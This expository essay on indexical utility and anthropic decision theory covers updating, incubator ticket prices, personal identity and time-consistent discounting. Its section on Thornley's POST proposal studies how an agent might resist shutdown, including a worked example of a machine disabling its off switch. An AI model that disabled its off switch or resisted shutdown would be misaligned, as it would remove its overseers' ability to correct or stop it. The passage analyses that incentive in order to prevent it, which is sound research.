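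Updating on existence causes more trouble when the agent's choice helps determine which worlds contain it. Suppose a flood has either spared or destroyed a distant city, with equal probability. If the city survived, people will enjoy 1,000 healthy years there. An engineer can predict whether a machine would press a button if he switched it on in a room with one. He switches it on if the city survived and he predicts that it will press the button, or if the city is gone and he predicts that it won't. Otherwise, he leaves it off. Pressing the button takes away one healthy year from people, and the machine's goal is to maximise the number of healthy years.

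| Policy | Where the machine exists | Value if it exists | Value over all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | City spared | 999 | 499.5 |
| Do not press | City destroyed | 0 | 500 |

A machine that assumes it exists when evaluating each policy will press the button, because it expects the city to be safe if it does. But the flood is over, so pressing saves nobody. It only changes which world the machine is in, and somebody loses a year of health as a result.

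Indexicalising the machine's utility function leads to the same mistake. Pressing is then worth 499.5 and not pressing is worth 0, because the spared city no longer counts in the world that lacks the machine. The two methods agree because the conditional value of a policy is its indexicalised value divided by the probability that the agent exists. Here that probability is one half under both policies, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. The methods give different results in the laboratory example, where the program that refuses never runs. Its conditional value is zero divided by zero, while its indexicalised value is whatever constant the designer chose.

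Benja Fallenstein's objection to updating depends on this difference. *SUDT* (Fallenstein, 2014) describes a simple version of updateless decision theory, in which the agent never discards a possible world. In one example, a coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, a predictor asks the agent to choose H or T, and the future goes well only if the agent chooses H. If it lands tails, the predictor asks nothing, and the future goes well only if the predictor predicted that the agent would have chosen T. An agent that updates on being asked knows that the coin landed heads and chooses H. The updateless agent chooses T, because that policy leads to a good future in 999 cases out of 1,000.

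A commenter replies that the right choice depends on what the agent wants. If the agent cares only about the world it is in, it can choose H without reasoning incorrectly. Fallenstein agrees that a decision theory should not overrule an agent's values. Fallenstein also grants that updating can be described as a change of values that gives the same utility to every outcome that does not contain the agent at its moment of choice.

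As a defence of updating, however, the redescription introduces a number that updating never needed, the utility of the agent's non-existence. The agent's choice depends on this number when its decision determines whether it exists, and Fallenstein finds nothing in the idea of learning from evidence that corresponds to it. If the only reason for adopting such values was to reproduce the effects of updating, it is odd that they determine some choices on their own. Fallenstein also imagines being a merely possible person whose choices could still affect the real world, and reports that such a person would not completely stop caring about it.

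These objections don't apply to an agent that really is indifferent to worlds without it. But in the coin example, the agent may live a full life in the tails world, which lacks only the moment of being asked. To choose H for this reason, the agent's concern must be so narrow that it excludes any world without someone who has exactly its present evidence. Most people who describe themselves as selfish would want things to go well for them after tails too.

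A comment on the later forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (evidential decision theory) tentatively accepts that updating may be right for agents with indexical values. The commenter worries, though, that nearly all moments at which agents exist might belong to agents that had long since rewritten themselves to stop updating, which would make moments with indexical values rare exceptions.

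### Refusing to compare lives of different lengths

Ann could also have no preference between being alive and being dead. Her preferences must then have a gap, so that improving one option a little doesn't make her prefer it. She can't value the two equally, because if death were equal to both a life worth 6 and a life worth 10, those lives would have to be equal to each other, but she prefers the second. A utility function can't represent this gap because it assigns one number to each outcome. She needs a separate scale for each length of life.

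The philosopher Elliott Thornley developed this idea in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) as a way to build artificial agents that do not resist being switched off. As with death, an agent that values its absence at zero avoids shutdown when its rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. Assigning absence a different constant value would prevent both only where that constant equals the value of continuing, which varies from one situation to the next.

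Thornley's condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states that an agent satisfying it has a preference between two histories only if they have the same length. Such an agent can prefer making ten paper clips to making six before it is switched off at noon, but it has no preference between either of those histories and any history that continues until evening.

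An agent is rarely certain how long its history will be, so POST needs a further rule for uncertain options. Thornley argues that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. For example, the agent could work out an option's value for each length, then average those values using the same weights for every option.

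Suppose a machine can try to disable its off switch. The attempt lowers the value of its work by 1 whether shutdown comes early or late, but cuts the chance of early shutdown from 90 per cent to 10 per cent.

| Option | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Ordinary expected utility | Equal weight on each length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 8 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Disable the switch | 4 | 7 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

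An ordinary maximiser disables the switch, because late shutdown is worth more and disabling the switch makes it more likely. In this example, a machine that ignores the probabilities of the lengths leaves the switch alone whatever the weights, because disabling it makes the outcome worse in both columns. If one option were better for early shutdown and the other for late shutdown, the choice would depend on the weights, so the designer would again have to choose numbers that the agent's other preferences do not determine.

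The rule for uncertain lengths also changes the last row of Ann's table. POST alone does not rank her two options, because death and a full life differ in length. If we add a rule that compares options only on the lengths both allow, it ignores immediate death, which the safe option cannot lead to, and the gamble wins by 10 to 6 whatever the risk of death. For a choice like this, the rule amounts to conditioning on survival. It would stop a machine from fighting its operators to stay on, but it would also give the machine no reason to avoid a fatal accident, unless the accident also spoiled its work within a history of the same length.

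In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman, Ziakas and colleagues trained agents to test whether they can learn such a pattern of choice. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on deep neural networks in gridworlds, simple games played on a board of squares. An agent can lengthen a game by moving onto a button. Its reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length, which encourages it to vary its choice.

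Cullen and colleagues score an agent on two measures. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible game length, and Usefulness measures how well it performs. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that Usefulness is measured relative to the length of the game. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short game and four in a long one. An agent that plays each length half the time and collects every coin gets a perfect relative score but averages 2.5 coins a game, while one that always pressed the button to get the long game could average four. The high scores therefore don't show that an agent can be neutral without producing less. Behaviour on a small board is also weak evidence about agents that can plan around their operators.

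Gaps in an agent's preferences also expose it to bad sequences of trades. Suppose the machine expects a long history worth 10, and someone offers it a short one instead. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. For the same reason, it may then trade the short history for a long one worth 6. Neither trade went against its preferences, but it ends up with a history it ranks below the one it started with.

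The machine can protect itself by never accepting an outcome it likes less than one it has already given up. It would then refuse the second trade and keep the short history. This rule makes its choices depend on its past as well as its current options, so two machines with the same preferences and options may choose differently because one of them once held something better.

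## Which of several copies does the function value?

The rules in the last section separate worlds that contain Ann from worlds that do not, but they don't determine what she should value if some people are exactly alike. One world may contain two people, either of whom could be Ann. Another may contain someone exactly like Ann who may or may not count as the same person.

The standard example is the incubator, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, each in a separate but identical room. Nobody can tell how the coin landed or whether anyone else exists. The machine offers every person a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If utility is proportional to money, what is the most a person should pay for the ticket?

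Philosophers have mostly asked what probability the person should give to tails. Some say 1/2, because the coin was fair and someone would exist either way. Others say 2/3, because two of the three situations she could be in follow tails. Armstrong avoids this dispute by keeping the coin's own probability of 1/2 and working out what each kind of agent would want everyone like it to do. Because the people are identical, they all buy the ticket or all refuse it.

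### Prices for people who care about everyone

Someone who wants the highest total welfare counts one loss of *x* on heads and two gains of 1 − x on tails:

½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive as long as the price is below 2/3. Someone who wants the highest average welfare counts the two gains on tails only once:

½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x

This person pays at most 1/2.

An observer who sees someone pay up to 2/3 can't tell what probability she gives to tails. She may give it 1/2 and count both tickets, or give it 2/3 and count only her own. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems, since one of the strongest arguments for having definite probabilities is that people without them accept losing bets.

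The most an agent that values average welfare would pay for a ticket also depends on how many bystanders the average includes, even though the bet doesn't affect them. With Ω bystanders who buy no tickets, this price is (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). It is 1/2 with no bystanders and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as their number grows.

A person might also care about everyone's welfare but only in worlds where he exists, like the indexical altruist in the last section. To find his price, we must specify which worlds contain him. Call the two people the machine can create Jack and Roger, and suppose that on heads it is equally likely to create either. The table gives the value that Jack's utility function assigns to buying the ticket in each world.

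| What Jack values | Heads, only Jack exists (probability ¼) | Heads, only Roger exists (¼) | Tails, both exist (½) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average welfare | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Total welfare, only where Jack exists | −x | 0 | 2 − 2x | 4/5 |
| Average welfare, only where Jack exists | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |

The price of 4/5 looks like the result of double counting, and for an ordinary altruist it is. A comment on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* shows this with a case in which nobody's existence is in doubt. A thousand altruists who reason identically wait in separate rooms. After the toss, one of them receives the offer on heads and two receive it on tails. An altruist who receives it correctly concludes that tails has a probability of 2/3. If she also counts the other buyer's gain on tails, she calculates

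⅓ · (−x) + ⅔ · 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3

and pays up to 4/5. But she has now counted the second buyer twice, because the chance of being that buyer is what made tails more likely. At a price of 0.75, the group loses 0.75 on heads and gains 0.50 on tails, so a policy of buying loses 0.125 on average.

In the incubator, a Jack who cares about people only where he exists expects to gain 0.0625 from the same policy. The difference of 0.1875 comes from the world that contains only Roger, whose loss this Jack ignores. For him, 4/5 is the right price. Armstrong at first saw no difference between this kind of altruism and the ordinary kind, since both give the same value to every world where Jack exists. A commenter answered that they differ in the world without Jack, where Roger makes the same choice for the same reasons.

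### The argument for a selfish price of 1/2

A selfish person in the incubator can't ask what an earlier self would have committed to, because he had no earlier self. On tails, the two people also want different things. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011) therefore relies on the further principle that agents should choose alike in any two problems with the same set-up, the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities for each decision.

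He applies the principle to a selfish person and a person who wants the highest average welfare. A selfish buyer gets −x on heads and 1 − x on tails. The buyer who cares about the average gets the same utilities, so the selfish buyer should also pay up to 1/2.

A commenter called Manfred gave a counterexample to the principle. Suppose the machine tosses two coins and creates one person after heads–heads, nobody after heads–tails, and one person after either tails–heads or tails–tails. There are still three possible people, and each still loses *x* if the first coin lands heads and gains 1 − *x* if it lands tails. But someone who wants the highest average welfare now pays up to 2/3, because the two people who gain are in separate worlds. Armstrong responded by requiring the two problems to have the same worlds with the same number of people in each. This removes the counterexample, but the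 principle still compares the agents' utilities only in worlds where they exist.

Wei Dai raised a problem for the view that a selfish person should choose like someone who averages over everybody who could be him. Suppose someone tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed and tells one more person the opposite. If you hear "heads", a ticket that pays 1 on heads seems to be worth up to 0.99. On this view, though, you should average over everybody who heard "heads". If the ticket's price is x, their average gain is 1 − x if the coin landed heads and −x if it landed tails, so you should pay at most 0.50. Dai points out that a person who chooses this way would never change his betting odds unless the evidence completely ruled out a possible world.

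Armstrong replied that averaging over all hundred people gives the expected price of 0.99. Dai answered that this wider average conflicts with Armstrong's result for the incubator. If the incubator tells someone she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket on heads, averaging over everyone who exists gives a price of 2/3, while averaging over those who could be her gives 1/2. So comparing selfishness to averaging does not settle whom the selfish person should average over.

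### An adviser already in the cell

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, which appeared in 2014, argues for a selfish price of 2/3. It imagines an adviser (a "gnome" in the post) sitting in each of the two cells before the coin toss. If a person appears in his cell, the adviser adopts that person's goals. If nobody appears, he doesn't care what happens. He doesn't know which cell he is in, so he considers four equally likely cases:

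- The coin lands heads and a person appears in his cell.
- The coin lands heads and his cell stays empty.
- The coin lands tails and he is in the first cell, where a person appears.
- The coin lands tails and he is in the second cell, where a person also appears.

When a person appears, the adviser rules out the empty cell. Two of the three remaining cases follow tails, so he recommends paying up to 2/3. This is ordinary updating on evidence, since the adviser was going to exist anyway and could have seen an empty cell. According to the post, there seems to be no reason for a selfish person to ignore the advice.

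The same reasoning would lead the advisers of altruists to recommend 4/5 for total welfare and 2/3 for average welfare, both of which are too high. The author explains that an adviser can share an altruist's goal before the toss because it concerns everyone who will exist, so he still cares about the person next door if his own cell stays empty. He can't share a selfish goal in advance, because there is a one in four chance that nobody will appear in his cell to have it.

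Armstrong suspected that the adviser in the empty cell was distorting the result. If that adviser adopts the goals of the nearest person instead of caring about nothing, his expected utility before the toss is

¼ · (−x) + ¼ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x

and he recommends 1/2. If he hates the person next door, he gains *x* from that person's loss on heads. This cancels the loss of *x* he would share if the person were in his own cell, so he recommends any price below 1. The people buying tickets are the same in every version, yet the advice changes with the motives of someone who never meets his client.

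The post's author replied that a person should follow an adviser only if the adviser's utilities match the person's own in worlds where the person exists and are constant across worlds where he doesn't. Only the original adviser meets both conditions. But the second condition assumes that a selfish person is indifferent between worlds without him, even if some of them contain somebody exactly like him.

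### What the world with only Roger is worth to Jack

Both sides agree that a selfish Jack who buys the ticket gets −x if he is the one person created on heads, and 1 − x on tails. They disagree about the world in which the machine creates only Roger, who reasons as Jack would and also pays *x*. If that world is worth 0 to Jack, buying the ticket is worth

¼ · (−x) + ¼ · 0 + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − 3x/4

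and he pays up to 2/3. If it is worth −x to him, as though he had lost the money himself, the total is ½ − x and he pays up to 1/2. The adviser in an empty cell used the zero. When Armstrong compared a selfish person with one who cares about the average, he in effect used −x.

The disagreement also appears if we build selfishness from other attitudes, as Armstrong sometimes does by modelling a selfish person as half altruist and half hater. On tails, the altruist adds the other person's gain and the hater subtracts it, so it cancels out in the mixture. If the hater also loses *x* on heads whoever exists, buying is worth −x/2 to him and 1 − 3x/2 to the altruist. The average is zero at a price of 1/2. But a hater called Jack might be pleased when only Roger exists and loses money. Jack's gain in that world would cancel his loss in the world where only he exists, so buying would be worth 0 to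 him, and the mixture's price would rise to 2/3.

In his 2017 paper, Armstrong drops the idea that selfish agents have a single price. He distinguishes two accounts of who counts as "me". On the physical account, I am whoever is physically continuous with me, so Jack places no value on a world that contains only Roger. On the psychological account, I am whoever continues my mental life. Roger is psychologically identical to Jack, so Jack values Roger as himself in the world where only Roger exists. A physically selfish Jack pays up to 2/3, and a psychologically selfish Jack pays up to 1/2.

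In everyday life, both accounts pick out the same continuous line of future selves for a selfish person to care about. "Selfish" only partly describes a utility function, because it doesn't determine the value of worlds in which a person has copies or a duplicate replaces him. The accounts extend the description to these worlds in different ways, and Armstrong thinks it is pointless to argue about which is correct. One reader objected that agreement about ordinary cases doesn't make both extensions equally good. People who had seen only flying birds might have disagreed about whether a penguin was a bird, but there could still have been a best answer.

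The choice also matters outside the incubator. Suppose a teleporter scans Jack, builds a copy of him elsewhere and destroys the original. Jack would step in willingly if he were psychologically selfish, but if he were physically selfish he may regard stepping in as death.

Each extension has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose the machine creates 1,000 people on tails instead of two, and on heads creates one of them at random. A physically selfish person pays up to 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, for the ticket, with no evidence about the coin except his own existence. A psychologically selfish person still pays 1/2. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* acknowledges that opponents could use a similar argument, in which a philosopher is almost certain without evidence that the universe is enormous, but does not consider it very strong.

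The psychological account treats Roger inconsistently. On heads, Jack counts Roger's loss as his own because the two are psychologically identical. On tails they are just as alike, but Jack ignores Roger's gain. The account therefore needs a further rule that a duplicate counts only when Jack is absent.

The physical account also needs to explain what makes the person created on heads the same as one of the people created on tails. Naming them Jack and Roger, or placing an adviser in each cell, makes it seem that there is an answer. The post's author later imagined an egoist who rejects both devices. The egoist asks why he should identify with whoever would have been in his cell if the coin had landed the other way, when they share no past, and he decides to pay no more than 1/2. A commenter replied that the egoist doesn't know how the coin landed, so he must still decide how much to care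 about each of the people he could be.

### When Jack and Roger learn their names

The same commenter pointed out that one kind of selfish person changes his price when he learns an irrelevant fact. In each world, this person values the average money held by everyone who, given what he currently knows, could be him. Before he learns his name, the average covers both people on tails and the only person on heads, so he pays up to 1/2.

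Now suppose he learns that he is Jack. On tails, only one person could still be him, and his calculation no longer includes the world that contains only Roger. This leaves tails at ½ and heads with Jack at ¼, odds of two to one, so he pays up to 2/3. He would pay the same if he learned that he was Roger. Yet before he learns his name, he refuses a ticket for 0.55, although he knows that he will want it whichever name he hears.

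Armstrong replied that this person doesn't have a coherent utility function over worlds. After he learns that he is Jack, he gives full weight to the world that contains only Jack and none to the world that contains only Roger. A function that values the ticket at −x in one of these worlds and 0 in the other must value an even chance of the two at −x/2, but before he learns his name, he values that chance at −x. No single utility function over the worlds produces both prices. A function that gives no weight to worlds without Jack sets the price at 2/3 both before and after he learns his name.

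A psychologically selfish Jack has a consistent function, because the world that contains only Roger is always worth −*x* to him if Roger buys. But when he knows his name, the most he will pay depends on whether he thinks Roger's decision is linked to his own. If he treats the decisions as separate, his purchase can cost him *x* only in the world that contains only Jack, so he pays up to 2/3. He stops at 1/2 only if he reasons that Roger would make the same choice in the other heads world and counts Roger's loss as his own. A physically selfish Jack pays up to 2/3 whether or not he thinks their decisions are linked.

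### Equally close successors

The rule that a duplicate counts only when the original is absent resembles Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of personal identity. On Nozick's theory, a person survives as her closest continuer, the later person who carries on her body and mental life better than anyone else. If two later people do so equally well, *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* takes the theory to imply that the original person ceases to exist and her continuers replace her.

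Suppose Ann enters a machine that destroys her body and makes one copy of her, whose life will be worth 6. If Ann values only her closest continuer, the outcome is worth 6 to her. If the machine instead makes two perfect copies, each with a life worth 6, neither is closer, so Ann has no closest continuer. She dies, and her utility function assigns zero to everything that follows. But if the operator erases one afternoon from one copy's memory, the other copy becomes the closest continuer and the outcome is worth 6 again. Ann would therefore give up almost 6 units of value to have the operator do this, even though the damaged copy is not her. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* objects more generally that the closest-continuer theory lets factors we ordinarily consider irrelevant decide whether a person survives.

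The result also depends on how the designer measures closeness. Suppose one successor has Ann's body and half her memories, while the other has a new body and all her memories. If the body has weight *b* and memory has weight 1 − *b*, the successors score (1 + *b*)/2 and 1 − *b*. Ann survives as the first if *b* is above one third, as the second if it is below, and as neither if it is exactly one third, where the scores tie.

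*The Closest Continuer View Revisited* (Slors, 2004) defends Nozick's view as a theory of what persons are, against the suspicion that it reduces "person" to a practical notion. A designer could use the closest-continuer rule in a utility function without settling that question, but ties between copies would still cause the same trouble.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1993) argues that if he divided into two people, he would not be identical to either, but his relation to each would contain everything that matters. He concludes that identity is not what matters. If Ann agrees, she can value both copies without deciding which of them is her. She then has to choose between adding the values of their lives and averaging them. Adding makes the outcome worth 12 and gives her a reason to duplicate herself as often as she can. If she averages them, the outcome is worth 6 and she is indifferent between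 one copy and two.

### Identical structures in a physical world

A designer might hope to avoid these questions by describing the world in purely physical terms. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, represents the world as a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state at each time step according to a fixed rule. An agent is a structure, meaning a pattern of states on a particular set of cells. To infer a structure's goals, Oesterheld considers the probability that someone who wanted to maximise a given utility function would have chosen that structure. He then applies Bayes' rule, which favours functions that the structure serves unusually well and functions that are plausible to begin with.

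In this model, a utility function assigns a number to the whole history of the world, and nothing in a history is marked as "me". Suppose the same pattern occupies the same cells at two different times. If an observer infers goals from the pattern alone, both copies get the same utility function. Oesterheld points out that neither could then have preferences about itself without having the same preferences about the other.

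He solves this by including the time step in the evidence about the structure. The cells already give its place, so the observer now has a place and a time, much like the centre of a centred world. He also considers giving both structures the same function but applying it only to the part of history that begins with each structure. He is wary of this because the past may depend on what an agent does now. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, based on a prediction of the agent's choice.

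In the incubator, adding a place and time to the description amounts to choosing one of the earlier answers. If Jack's function values only money held by the person in Room 1, and on heads the machine is equally likely to fill either room, then a world with only Room 2 occupied is worth nothing to him. The price is then 2/3, as on the physical account. If the function instead values money held by anyone with Jack's pattern, it covers both people on tails, and the price is 2/3 if their money is added and 1/2 if it is averaged.

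### Odds that follow from goals

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that when copies bet on which copy they are, their odds express only their goals. She adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Someone goes to sleep, and scientists make five copies of her and destroy the original. They assign the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to the copies at random and feed each copy in proportion to its number for a year. Each copy then wakes and has to bet on its own number before it can notice its size.

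Because the copies have the same evidence, they all make the same bet. If they want to maximize the group's total winnings, they should bet on 1, since two of them will win. But they might care more about copies with more mass. If their masses end up proportional to their numbers, the copy with 10 has ten eighteenths of the total mass and the two copies with 1 together have two eighteenths, so they should bet on 10.

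In general, if copy *i*'s winnings have weight cᵢ in the shared goal, the copies should bet as if the probability of being copy *i* were

pᵢ = cᵢ / Σ cⱼ

Adlam describes these weights as something like a "caring measure", a term the philosopher Hilary Greaves used for the branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics. Rationality may rule out negative weights, since copies that used them would accept bets on which every copy loses, but it doesn't select any particular set of non-negative weights. For the copies, the goal alone determines the best odds, whereas someone facing an ordinary uncertain event, such as when a sleeper will wake, needs evidence as well as a goal to find them.

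Adlam applies this to Boltzmann brains, short-lived observers that form by chance out of disordered matter. Some physical theories imply that many more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people have experiences just like yours. If you care equally about all these observers, you should bet that you are a Boltzmann brain. But most Boltzmann brains vanish before they can spend any winnings, so you could reasonably give them no weight and bet that you are an ordinary person.

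Someone could accept all this and still think there is a correct probability of being a particular copy, even if bets don't reveal it. The philosopher Adam Elga, for example, holds that people in the same world with identical experiences should consider themselves equally likely to be any of them. Adlam argues separately that reason does not require this principle.

Her argument concerns copies within a single world. She sets aside mixed cases such as the incubator, where people are also uncertain which world is actual. There, the price depends on both facts and goals. If the coin lands tails with probability *q*, and the goal gives weight *g* to a gain on tails and *h* to a loss on heads, the highest price is

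q · g / (q · g + (1 − q) · h)

Total welfare has *g* = 2 and *h* = 1. Average welfare and psychological selfishness both have *g* = 1 and *h* = 1, while physical selfishness has *g* = 1 and *h* = ½, because Jack exists in only half of the heads worlds. If the coin lands tails nine times in ten, the price rises from 1/2 to 0.90 for a psychologically selfish person and from 2/3 to about 0.95 for a physically selfish one. They can find *q* by testing the coin, but they can't work out what *h* should be that way.

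## Do the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves, ages or divides?

Copies of Ann can want different things because "me" refers to a different person for each of them. Ann on Monday and Ann on Tuesday can disagree for much the same reason if her utility function refers to "today".

Suppose an agent values only what happens today and tomorrow. On Tuesday morning she must choose between a benefit worth 5 that arrives that evening and one worth 9 that arrives on Wednesday. On Monday she doesn't yet value anything that happens on Wednesday, so she compares 5 with 0 and wants to take the 5. On Tuesday, Wednesday is tomorrow, so she compares 5 with 9 and takes the 9.

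A lawyer can profit from this. On Monday, Ann pays him 1 for a contract that obliges her to take the 5. On Tuesday, she pays him 1 to cancel it. She then takes the 9, as she would have without a contract, but she has paid the lawyer 2. If she foresees on Monday that she will cancel the contract, she will pay only for one that nobody can cancel.

Now suppose Ann counts everything until her death, which she knows will come on Wednesday night. She prefers the 9 on both days. If she knows she will die on Tuesday night, she prefers the 5 on both days. The lawyer can't make money from her in either case.

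Ann's choice may still change if she learns something. If a doctor tells her on Tuesday that she has only hours to live, she takes the 5. But on Monday she would already have approved of the plan "take the 9 unless a doctor tells me I have only hours to live". Dynamic consistency means that an agent will still judge a plan best when the time comes if it judges that plan best now, and the plan can include conditions.

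### A traveller between two towns

Suppose Ann is in Aldham on Monday and will be in Bexley from Tuesday on, whatever she does. On Tuesday she has to award a grant, which the winner will spend on Wednesday. It would do 5 units of good in Aldham or 9 in Bexley. If Ann values only the town she is in when she decides, then on Monday she wants the grant to go to Aldham, and on Tuesday she wants it to go to Bexley. The lawyer can sell her the same pair of services as before. If she values only Aldham, she prefers the 5 units in Aldham on both days.

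"Here" can also mean wherever Ann is when the benefit arrives. She knows on Monday that she will be in Bexley on Wednesday, so she favours Bexley throughout. But this reading gives an agent a reason to move to a better place instead of improving its own. A designer who wants a sharp limit that travels with the agent has to choose between an agent whose preferences change as it moves and one that can gain by moving somewhere better. The designer has no such choice with time, because "today" would exclude nothing if it meant the day the benefit arrives.

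Making the weight fall gradually with distance doesn't solve the traveller's problem. If the towns are 10 km apart and Ann's weight falls exponentially to 0.37 over that distance, then when she is in Aldham the 9 in Bexley is worth 3.3 to her, so she prefers the 5 in Aldham. When she is in Bexley, the 5 in Aldham is worth 1.8, so she prefers the 9. The weights of the two towns swap when she travels from one to the other, whatever the formula. An agent that may travel between any two places can keep the same ranking only if distance makes no difference to it. Weighting by time causes less trouble because Ann moves through time in one direction and can no longer affect the days behind her.

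### Which weights on the future are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which weights on future rewards avoid these reversals. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at time *k* gives to a reward at time *t*. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every *t* from *k* onwards

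where α(k) is a positive number that may be different at each time *k*. In other words, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it ages, but it may not change the ratios between them. Rescaling the weights is harmless, just as it is for utilities. If the ratio between two days does change, someone can offer the agent a pair of rewards on those days that it ranks one way under the old weights and the other way under the new ones.

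Here are the weights that four agents give to Tuesday and Wednesday, together with their choices between the 5 and the 9.

| Rule | Weights on Monday | Weights on Tuesday | Choice on Monday | Choice on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only today and tomorrow | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Everything until death on Wednesday night | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Each day of delay halves the weight | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1 and 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
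| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + days of delay) | 1/2 and 1/3 | 1 and 1/2 | 9 | 5 |

The hyperbolic agent also reverses its choice, but in the opposite direction. It plans to wait for the larger reward, but takes the smaller one when that one is close.

If the weight depends only on the length of the delay, the agent's preferences stay consistent only if each extra day removes the same fraction of the remaining weight. This is called exponential discounting, or geometric discounting when time comes in steps. Strotz (1955) first showed that consistency requires it, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, and Lattimore and Hutter derive his result from their own. A horizon of two days is inconsistent because it keeps all of the weight for one day of delay and then removes it all. A fixed lifetime is consistent because its weights depend on the date, so the limit gets closer each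 day.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime for this reason. Its agent cares about every step up to a given one and nothing afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter object that the designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. That drawback seems avoidable if value stops at death and the agent has a probability for each possible date. Let S(t) be the chance, estimated at the start, that Ann is alive on day *t*. Once she has reached day *k*, her chance of being alive on day *t* is S(t)/S(k). These weights are the original ones divided by S(k), which is all the theorem requires. Ann can therefore stick to her plans without knowing when she will die, however her risk of death rises with age. If the risk is the same every day, the weights are exponential, which Lattimore and Hutter mention as a philosophical justification for exponential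 discounting.

An agent whose preferences are inconsistent over time can end up with no reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can collect a single reward by stopping, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that values only the present step and the next always prefers to stop at the next one, so it never stops and never gets a reward. An agent that discounts each step by 10 per cent plans at the start to stop at the third step, and does so. An agent that values the first ten steps equally, and no later steps, stops at the tenth.

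An agent that foresees its own changes of mind can treat its later selves as other players in a game. If the two-step agent expects to stop at the next step, it waits. Otherwise it stops now, because everything after the next step is beyond its horizon. Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two stable arrangements, in which the agent stops either at the first odd step, for a reward of 1/2, or at the first even step, for 2/3. They call the lack of a unique answer another reason to use consistent weights.

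Slightly inconsistent preferences do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, judged by its initial weights, is at most a sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. If the agent discounts by 10 per cent a step and ignores everything more than 100 steps ahead, this sum is less than a thousandth of one full reward. If it has a sharp horizon and doesn't discount, a new time step comes within the horizon at full weight on every step, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead have this kind of horizon. It rarely seems to hurt their play, and Lattimore and Hutter presume this is because few games reward delay in this way.

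### Spohn's argument from not knowing the date

In one sense, the Ann who cares about today and tomorrow never changed her preferences. On both days she gave full value to a benefit "tomorrow" and none to a benefit "the day after tomorrow". In *Indexical utility*, Spohn (2024) distinguishes between the utility of a benefit described by how far in the future it is and the utility of the same benefit described by its date. In his example, someone always values $100 in a week at 10. On 1 November they value $100 on 8 November at 10, and a day later they value it at 11, although the value they give to money at each distance has stayed the same.

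Economists call constancy in the first sense time invariance. An agent's preferences are stationary if delaying two rewards by the same amount doesn't change how it ranks them. Spohn notes that any two of time invariance, stationarity and dynamic consistency entail the third. Ann with her two-day horizon has only time invariance. Ann with a fixed date of death has only dynamic consistency, because a benefit two days away matters to her on Monday but not on Tuesday. Spohn also cites experiments by the economist Yoram Halevy in which only 45 to 60 per cent of subjects had time-invariant preferences.

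Spohn uses the distinction for a new argument that discounting should be exponential. Let u(n) be the utility of a benefit *n* days from now. Suppose Ann isn't sure what day it is, and thinks a certain date is *n* days away with probability *x* and n + 1 days away otherwise. She values a benefit on that date at the average

v(date) = x · u(n) + (1 − x) · u(n + 1)

and a benefit on the following day at

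v(next day) = x · u(n + 1) + (1 − x) · u(n + 2)

Dividing the second value by the first gives the rate at which she discounts from one date to the next. This rate would be u(n + 1)/u(n) if she knew that the date was *n* days away, and u(n + 2)/u(n + 1) if she knew that it was *n* + 1 days away. Spohn argues that her actual rate must be one of these, since she knows that one of them is right and has no reason to let the rate vary with her uncertainty. But the formulas make her actual rate a weighted average of the two, with some weight on each, so it can equal one of them only if they are the same. Repeating the argument for every *n* shows that the rate is constant, which is exponential discounting.

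The averaging formulas rest on modest assumptions. Learning the date must not be good or bad news in itself, and the fact that a benefit will arrive on some date must not be evidence about today's date. The claim about the rate is harder to accept. A hyperbolic discounter who thinks the date equally likely to be one or two days away gets a rate of 0.70 from the formulas, between the 2/3 and 3/4 she would use if she knew. That seems reasonable, just as someone who knows that a painting is worth either 100 or 300 can sensibly value it at 200.

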